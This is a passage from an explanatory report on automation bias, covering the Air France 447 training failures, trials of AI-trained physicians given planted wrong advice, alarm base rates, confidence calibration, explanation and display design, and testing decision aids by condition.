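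In alternate law and in turbulence, the copilots had to keep the wings level by hand while barely moving the nose. At that altitude, the aircraft normally flies at an angle close to the one that sets off the stall warning. They also had to work out what was wrong, because the displays listed the consequences of the failure in quick succession but showed no message that the airspeed measurements had failed. Later the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds dropped so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the copilot lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

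All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed. The copilot at the controls had done the simulator exercise in February 2009, four months before the accident, and his colleague had done it in December 2008. But they knew in advance what the exercise contained. The simulated failure also appeared as a simple disagreement between readings, without the many warnings that the real one set off over the Atlantic.

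The copilots had practiced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on their first Airbus, the smaller A320. They flew those exercises at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Their refresher training did not cover stalls. They also had no real experience of flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane.

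BEA concluded that the training did not suit the situation the crew faced, partly because it could not reproduce the shock of a sudden failure. Earlier losses of airspeed readings on similar aircraft suggest that the problem went beyond these pilots. BEA found that crews in those incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. Because those crews kept roughly to their flight path, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities assumed that having a procedure kept the risk under control.

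BEA also criticised the design of the displays and the stall warning, so training was only part of the failure. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) explains that Air France was accused, among other things, of not training crews for icing of the probes despite the known risk. Both companies said they would appeal.

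### Practising surprise

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) supports BEA's criticism of predictable exercises. The study tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on stalls, wind shear and engine failures during take-off, all of which airlines routinely practise. The pilots responded well when the events came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were more varied and less appropriate when the same events came unexpectedly. A pilot can therefore pass the standard exercise every year without showing that she could handle the same event when she doesn't expect it.

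Trainers can make exercises less predictable by varying when a failure occurs, how it first appears on the displays and what else is happening at the time. They can also run sessions in which nothing fails. In the chemical plant's schedule, the instructor should therefore neither announce the type of failure nor hold failures back until the last half hour. Even then, people in a simulator generally expect something to go wrong. BEA also warned that a simulator can hardly reproduce all the faults that can cause a loss of airspeed information, because there are so many.

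Regulators changed what pilots practise. BEA recommended mandatory, regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The rules were also a response to the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo a few months before Air France 447. The Colgan captain had reacted to a stall warning by pulling the nose up.

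### Practising as a crew

The Air France copilots also failed to work as a team. Airlines teach teamwork through crew resource management (CRM), which covers how crew members divide tasks, speak up, lead and make decisions together. It is meant to ensure that one person flies the aircraft while another works out what is wrong, and that each knows what the other is doing.

On flight 447 the captain left the cockpit without formally naming the copilot at the controls as his deputy. The other copilot, who had more than twice as many flying hours and a management post at the airline, quickly took the lead after the autopilot switched off, though neither of them said so. He noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend, but did not make sure that it happened. He briefly took over the controls, but his colleague took them back without announcing it. BEA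 describes the result as "willing but chaotic cooperation". Air France's training did not systematically prepare copilots to act as relief captain.

A second person is a weak safeguard unless the two have practised checking each other. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students did no better than students who worked alone. Crew resource management (CRM) teaches the second person specific actions, such as calling out a deviation, repeating the call if nothing changes and using an agreed phrase to take control. The same habits would suit a control room in which one operator repairs a fault and another checks the diagnosis.

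Researchers have good evidence that crew resource management training changes how crews behave, but much less that it prevents accidents. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and put more of it into practice, but the evidence did not show whether it made flying safer. Airline accidents are so rare that an airline could train its crews badly for years before its safety record showed it.

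In the meantime, airlines have to rely on their instructors' judgement, which was unreliable at Air France. The rules required instructors to assess CRM at each pilot's annual check, but BEA found that they used different methods and criteria, so the airline could not compare one crew with another.

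## Does teaching people about AI protect them from its errors?

Practicing with an automated aid that fails requires a simulator and an instructor. Many employers will offer a course on AI instead, and almost any relevant course will satisfy the EU's AI literacy requirement. Several recent experiments tested whether people with this kind of training still accept wrong advice from AI.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

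In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, conducted in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual references.

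Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
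| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages include three cases in which all the doctors received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, doctors with faulty advice ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for the other doctors.

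The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the model's age matters little here because the researchers supplied the errors. A doctor using a newer model would get wrong advice less often, but nothing in the trial suggests that she would be better at spotting it.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to AI errors, but not that the training had no effect. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

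### Is it automation bias?

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the known effect of any misleading information. If so, the doctors might have done as badly after reading the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. The trial can't rule this out, because all its planted errors came from a machine.

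*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an older experiment that varied the source of advice, gives the reply some support. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People changed their answers more often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when it was described as still in testing. These results count changes towards both right and wrong advice, but they don't suggest that people simply defer to machines.

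Zwaan and colleagues are probably right that the trial shows little about machines in particular. Wrong advice from a machine is still as dangerous to patients as wrong advice from any other source, and perhaps more so, since a faulty model can mislead every doctor who uses it. Their point matters more for what a course should teach. If doctors follow wrong advice from any source, learning how a language model predicts words may help them less than practice in checking a suggested diagnosis against the patient's file.

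The gap between the groups may also have a simpler cause, since one group got good advice on six cases and the other on only three. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial, suggests how much good advice can help. AI-trained doctors in Pakistan were given either a language model and conventional references or the references alone. Sixty doctors took part and 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

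If good advice adds 27.5 points, removing it from half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, which is the whole gap that Qazi and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because doctors who had the model scored much higher in one trial than in the other. But doctors who received faulty advice may have done no worse on those cases than they would have without advice. To find out, the trial would have needed some cases without advice.

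### Did the course make doctors better users?

Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the 27.5-point gain measures the effect of access to a model, not of training. Goh and colleagues found a difference of only two points when they gave GPT-4 to US doctors without training them to use it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the Pakistani doctors without a model scored far lower than their American counterparts (42.6% compared with 74%), which left the model more room to help.

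Working alone, the model outscored the trained doctors who used it by 11.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Trained doctors seem to have gained too little from a good model in this trial and to have been less accurate when given faulty advice in the other. A course that only made doctors more suspicious might reduce the harm from faulty advice, but it might also reduce what they gain from a good model.

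Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that a chatbot made some medical students' diagnoses more accurate and others' less accurate. After an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, mostly those who had done poorly at first, fell for 26 and did not change for the other 94.

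Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. A student who changes her answer because of a chatbot is correct to call it influential, whether the new answer is better or worse. The study also cannot show the lecture's effect, because every student was meant to receive it.

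### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn also used their survey to ask whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to be overconfident, and people with a lot to be more discerning. They scored each participant's background by combining answers to two quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much the person had heard or read about AI.

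People who knew a little about AI relied on its advice more than those who knew the least. The estimated chance that someone changed an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. The rise was steeper for familiarity alone, from 19% among people who had heard least about AI to a peak of 29%.

Changing answers more often did not necessarily mean more overreliance, because a change was right when the advice was correct and the first answer wrong. The fall at the top is also less certain than the rise, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. More encouragingly, among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI improved their answers about half the time when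 they changed them on the AI's advice. Those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time.

This evidence compares people who already differed, and it dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers have since repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high on the knowledge questions.

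The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chances of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

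The cadets' apparently calibrated trust may not come from their education in AI. Once the researchers controlled for group membership, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, including their military training, and they took the survey three years later. Fewer than half of those invited completed it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). These figures are hard to interpret. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject it nearly every time. The count probably includes people who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

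### Comparing trained and untrained people

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to training or no training. The trained half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The untrained half read only a general introduction. All the students then received ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematical puzzles, four of which were wrong.

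| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. Half the advice on these puzzles was wrong, and the students who read the text misjudged the advice slightly more often overall than those who didn't (43% compared with 38%). If ChatGPT had been wrong on only one puzzle in ten and the students had behaved the same way, the gap would have been wider (38% compared with 23%).

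This is one very small experiment, and the students spent an average of four minutes on the text. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Neither result is much evidence about the effects of a 20-hour course, but together they show that a trainer can't assume training will even change reliance in the right direction.

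A longer workshop with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether the model would answer a question satisfactorily, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the question or continued the conversation. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

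Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while the others accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were not significantly more likely to reject the good questions, so the workshop seems to have made them somewhat better at telling good questions from incomplete ones, as well as more suspicious. Their final answers were slightly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

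The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. But the result fits the experiments with simulated process control, in which warnings had little effect and practice had more.

Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire answers about their views of AI and their own thinking habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Self-assessment may even be misleading. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people worked on reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Those who used ChatGPT did better but overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves most AI literate overestimated the most. An employer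 who evaluates a course by asking staff whether they now feel competent could therefore mistake overconfidence for success.

### What a course can supply

A course can teach operators the terms they need to report an aid's errors. Someone who knows the difference between an omission error and a commission error can report that the aid gave no alert, or that it gave a wrong instruction, and an engineer can act on either report. Similar teaching in Skitka's flight simulator also reduced commission errors, but not omission errors.

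Training can also teach operators the known failures of their particular system. This is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which gives them no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. For the Patriot crews, a list of the system's known misclassifications would probably have helped more than an explanation of how the software worked.

Finally, a course can teach operators what to check, in what order, and what would justify refusing the advice. The satellite controller might learn to check when the debris was last observed before she accepts a manoeuvre. She will still need to practise on cases where the advice is wrong, or she may go through the steps without taking in what she sees. Designers can also help her as she decides, for instance with accuracy cues like those Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM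 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

To find out what such a course achieves, researchers would randomly assign working operators to take it or to spend the same hours on training unrelated to AI. Both groups would then handle the same mixture of cases, some with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. If T stands for the average score of trained operators and U for that of untrained ones, the effect of the course on their vulnerability is

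(T with right advice − T with wrong advice) − (U with right advice − U with wrong advice).

A negative result means that wrong advice lowers trained operators' scores less than untrained operators' scores. Qazi and colleagues measured only the first bracket of the formula. A course that taught people to ignore the machine would also produce a negative result, by lowering their scores when the advice was right, so researchers would need to report all four averages as well as the result. Scores on cases without advice would show whether wrong advice does any harm beyond the loss of good advice.

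Such a trial would need to be larger than most of those above. Suppose untrained operators follow half of the wrong recommendations and the course reduces this to 35%. If each operator meets three wrong recommendations, and each operator's decisions are moderately correlated (0.3), the researchers would need about 180 operators for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also give everyone an unannounced retest some months later, since operators may not meet a serious error until long after the course.

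## What should a recommendation show, and how should operators read it?

An operator who knows that her decision aid can be wrong still has to judge each recommendation. Knowing how often similar recommendations are right helps her do this, but that rate depends on more than the quality of the aid.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector in a chemical plant checks 10,000 readings, ten of which come from real faults. It catches nine of the ten and raises false alarms on 1% of the other 9,990 readings, or about 100. The operator gets about 109 alarms, of which nine, or about 8%, are real.

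The manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, because it classifies about 9,899 of the 10,000 readings correctly. But a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 9,990 correctly and miss every fault. The operator needs a different figure, the share of alarms that are right, and this depends on the base rate, which is how common faults are in the first place:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of a fault before the alarm × (share of faults caught ÷ share of false alarms).

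In the example, that is 10/9,990 × 0.9/0.01 ≈ 0.09, or about one real alarm for every 11 false ones. The alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 90, but faults are so rare that it is still probably false. In an older plant with 100 faults in 10,000 readings, about 48% of the same detector's alarms would be real, so a good record at one site is a poor guide to another.

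The operator shouldn't ignore an alarm that is right 8% of the time, because it raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 8%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the chance to 89% if it also indicated a fault and its mistakes were independent of the detector's. If both relied on the same broken sensor, the second check might add nothing.

### What 90% confidence means

Many aids attach a confidence score to each recommendation. If the scores are calibrated, about 90 of every 100 recommendations scored at 90% are right.

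An organisation can check this against its records by collecting, say, 200 past recommendations with scores close to 90% and counting how many were right. About 180 should be, and if only 150 are, the aid is overconfident. Twenty recommendations would be too few, because an aid with perfectly calibrated scores would still get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. The records must include recommendations that operators rejected. The organisation should also repeat the count for different conditions, since scores can be right on average but far too high at night or during a start-up.

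If an aid is right 90% of the time, giving every recommendation a score of 90% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help operators decide which ones to check. Operators also need to know what the score refers to. A 90% score for the diagnosis that a pump is failing does not mean there is a 90% chance that replacing it is the right response.

Confidence scores are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. A typical classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories it learned in training, even when an input belongs to none of them, and it may put nearly all of it on one. Checking the scores against past records won't expose the problem if the records contain no such inputs.

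One remedy is to show a separate score for how familiar the input is. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used an aid for diagnosing skin cancer that compares each image with similar training images at several stages of the network's processing. For one image, the aid gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, so a user who saw only the melanoma score would have had no reason to doubt it.

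People may need help to use such scores. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 members of the British public 15 cases each, after different introductions to the aid. Examples of good or bad predictions had little effect on how well people's trust matched the aid's performance. A warning that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the prediction had an inconsistent effect on their ratings of individual cases. Unsurprisingly, their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, because nobody told them which predictions were right.

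### Four questions for any output

Suppose the plant's aid displays "Coolant pump 3 failing, 90%". Before acting on it, the operator can ask:

- *How old are the data?* A reading from ten minutes ago may describe a problem that a colleague has already fixed.
- *Where did they come from?* Three warnings that all depend on one pressure sensor amount to one warning.
- *In what conditions has anyone tested the aid?* If the tests covered only steady running, the 90% may mean little during a start-up. (How to run such tests is a matter for the next section.)
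- *What would show it to be wrong?* If the pump is failing, the flow after it should be falling. A steady flow would count against the diagnosis.

A designer can put the answers to the first three questions on the screen beside the recommendation. The fourth takes some thought, and the operator should answer it before she looks at the readings. Some of the Berlin students looked at their readings without taking them in. An operator is probably less likely to do that with a flow reading if she has already decided that a steady flow would rule out a failing pump.

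### Describing the situation or commanding an action

Designers must also choose whether to present the recommendation as a status display, which describes the situation and leaves the response to the operator, or as a command display, which gives the action to take.

The aircraft icing experiment mentioned earlier compared the two. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots equally among a status display, a command display and no display. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

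A mistake about where the ice is can be disastrous, because ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but generally has to raise it to recover from a tail stall.

Pilots without a display stalled 30% of the time. When results for the two displays were combined, pilots with a display stalled 18% of the time if its information was accurate and 89% of the time if it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm on command displays and was especially harmful in unfamiliar icing conditions.

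If these rates held on every approach with ice, a display that was right 70% of the time would lead to a stall on about 39% of them (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), compared with 30% without a display. The display would have to be right about 83% of the time to do no worse than having no display. The real threshold could be higher, since pilots might rely more on a more reliable display and so stall more often when it was wrong.

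Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, later suggested that a command display may be better when the pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even though some commands will be wrong. A status display may be better when there is time to think or when a wrong action would have severe consequences. It may therefore suit the controller who has an hour to decide about her satellite, as well as many doctors.

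The experiment was small, and a status display is only a partial remedy, because wrong information did harm even when the display just described the ice. Bragg and colleagues therefore planned to show pilots the diagnosis along with a history of how the icing had developed and a continuously updated indicator of the system's reliability.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested a reliability indicator on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each doctor worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

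One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a two-part cue, described in the trial plan by Qazi and colleagues. The first part was ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each gave a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour: red if it was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

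Doctors who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain at the lower end would hardly justify showing the cue, but one at the upper end would offset most of the 14-point drop that faulty advice caused in the earlier physician trial.

All the doctors in the second group saw both parts of the cue, so the trial can't show which part worked. The case-by-case rating probably mattered more, because it singled out the doubtful recommendations. But the general accuracy figure might have made all the doctors more careful. To find out, researchers would need four groups: one that sees neither part, one that sees only the rating, one that sees only the accuracy figure, and one that sees both.

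The overall result also doesn't show what happens when the rating is wrong. A green light on bad advice could do more harm than no light, by persuading a doctor that she needn't check it. The trial may have overstated how well the rating would work in practice, because GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations into which people had inserted errors. It may well give its own mistakes a high rating, and the other two models may make the same mistakes.

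Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a warning was more likely to be correct than it would usually be. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, a red light is correct 80% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, it is correct about 17% of the time, and doctors may learn to ignore it.

A follow-up should therefore use fewer wrong recommendations, include some misleading lights, and test real people. Simulating users, as Lebiere and colleagues did with their model of memory, is an inexpensive way to choose which displays to try, but whether a simulated doctor heeds a red light depends on what the programmers assumed about doctors. Researchers can also simulate the workplace and test real doctors in it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment with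 38 intensive-care physicians in a physical simulation, which is closer to their work than written cases are.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

A red light gives the operator a reason to look harder but doesn't show her what is wrong. Many designers hope an explanation will, because if she can see how the machine reached its answer, she may spot the step where it went wrong. But a fluent explanation may also make any answer more convincing, including a wrong one. Recent experiments support both views.

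Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, provide some of the best evidence in favour of showing explanations. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each with no aid or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without an aid (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

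Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The reasoning seems to have done no harm, but it didn't help them reject bad advice. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

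The list of five possible diagnoses had the worst results. When its first diagnosis and the explanation for it were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because the five look like a complete set.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found clearer signs of persuasion among people without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on ten of every 12 images. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

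| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map of the image | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. The AI was usually right, so people still gained more on average from the explanation (7.7 points) than from the prediction alone (4.8 points). By the same arithmetic, the explanation would have been worse than the prediction alone if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. An explanation can therefore look useful on average even if it makes people worse at catching errors.

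Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. But the doctors had a much harder task, naming a disease from a photograph, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further. A doctor who abandoned her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would have counted as unaffected. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study after *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, therefore goes too far in describing the doctors' expertise as a "firewall". A comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing evidence that expertise helps, since the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

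Specialists can be misled when an explanation looks well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an aid that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw the aid's answer, judged whether its citations supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

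When the doctor was wrong and the aid was right, she adopted its answer 77% of the time if she thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if she didn't. When the doctor was right and the aid was wrong, she kept her own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if she saw support for the aid's answer, and in 23 of 25 if she didn't.

The researchers did not vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the doctors had good reason to be guided by the citations, because the aid was right on 93% of the questions where most of them thought the citations supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. Because the citations were a good sign that the aid was right, they were very misleading when it was wrong.

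Earlier studies are just as divided. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when they saw explanations as well as predictions. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not prevent the drop.

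In five experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than working out the answer unaided. "Pump 3 is failing because its outlet pressure has dropped by a third since 02:10" meets this condition, because the operator can check the pressure in a few seconds. "The overall pattern resembles earlier pump failures" sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to check. A citation may or may not meet the condition, because a clinician can quickly see that a source discusses the right disease, but establishing that it supports this answer for this patient can take much longer.

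### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also hide the machine's answer until the operator has recorded her own. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such features reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The features helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

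Two recent experiments tested the effect of making a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested 240 trainee teachers in China, some of whom worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations, half of which were misleading, and those who recorded their own judgement first were less susceptible to the misleading ones. Xu and colleagues also randomly varied the order for both the public and the physicians. In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion first did worse when it was wrong. But the order made no detectable difference to overall final accuracy, probably because the AI was usually right. Everett and colleagues likewise found no overall benefit when doctors made their judgement first.

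Deciding first therefore mainly protects against bad advice, and only partly. The doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues all answered before they saw the aid's answer, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the aid was wrong. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

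Committing to an answer can also make people cling to it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors were wrong and the aid was right, the doctors failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. A machine that makes the same mistake as the operator can reinforce the error. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and advice that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced it. An operator whose answer matches the machine's should therefore ask whether both depend on the same evidence.

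*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that most forcing methods still explain only the machine's preferred answer. It proposes that aids should instead help people weigh the options they are considering. A plant operator who suspected a blocked valve would then see the evidence for and against that, as well as the evidence about the pump. The idea is attractive, but the radiology experiment suggests caution, because its list of diagnoses also gave reasons for and against several options and had poor results. Unlike in this proposal, though, the machine chose and ranked the options, which may have been the problem.

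Requiring operators to make their own diagnosis before they see the aid's takes time, and people dislike it. If the plant operator in the first example spent five minutes diagnosing each of the 109 alarms, she would spend about nine hours on them. She can't do it at all if a fault needs a response within a minute. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduced overreliance most were often those that people found frustrating or cumbersome. An operator who resents the extra step can get past it by typing the first answer that comes to mind.

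A plant could limit the drawbacks of hiding the aid's answer by doing so only when a wrong action would be dangerous and there is time to think, and in a random tenth of other cases. The plant could also use the random cases to measure how often operators are right without the aid, which it needs to know to tell whether the aid and the operator do better together.

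## How can trust be matched to what a system has been tested to do?

Operators can match their trust in a machine to its abilities only if someone has measured those abilities. The four steps are testing the machine, working out when its advice is worth checking, testing the operators, and then gradually widening the machine's authority.

### Testing each function in each condition

A single accuracy figure depends on which cases the testers chose. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that sorts photographs of pets and is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% in a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be right 90.7% of the time. All three figures are averages over cats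 and dogs, so none of them gives the program's accuracy on a picture of a dog, which is 85%.

An organisation needs to record a program's test results in a table, not just as an average. For a program that helps satellites avoid collisions, the rows might be its functions (predicting orbits, estimating the collision probability, choosing a manoeuvre) and the columns the conditions (quiet sun, solar storm, debris that nobody has observed for days). Each cell holds the number of trials and the number of failures. The organisation can use these counts to calculate an average weighted for the cases it actually gets, but an average alone doesn't show how the results differ between cells. Empty cells show where the program is untested and nobody has grounds for trusting it.

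Wiesbrock, who works on obstacle detection for trains, wants test cases to appear in proportion to how often they occur on the line. A test set built this way gives a fair average but contains very few rare cases. Testers can add extra rare cases, report them separately, and give them less weight in the average.

### How little a clean record proves

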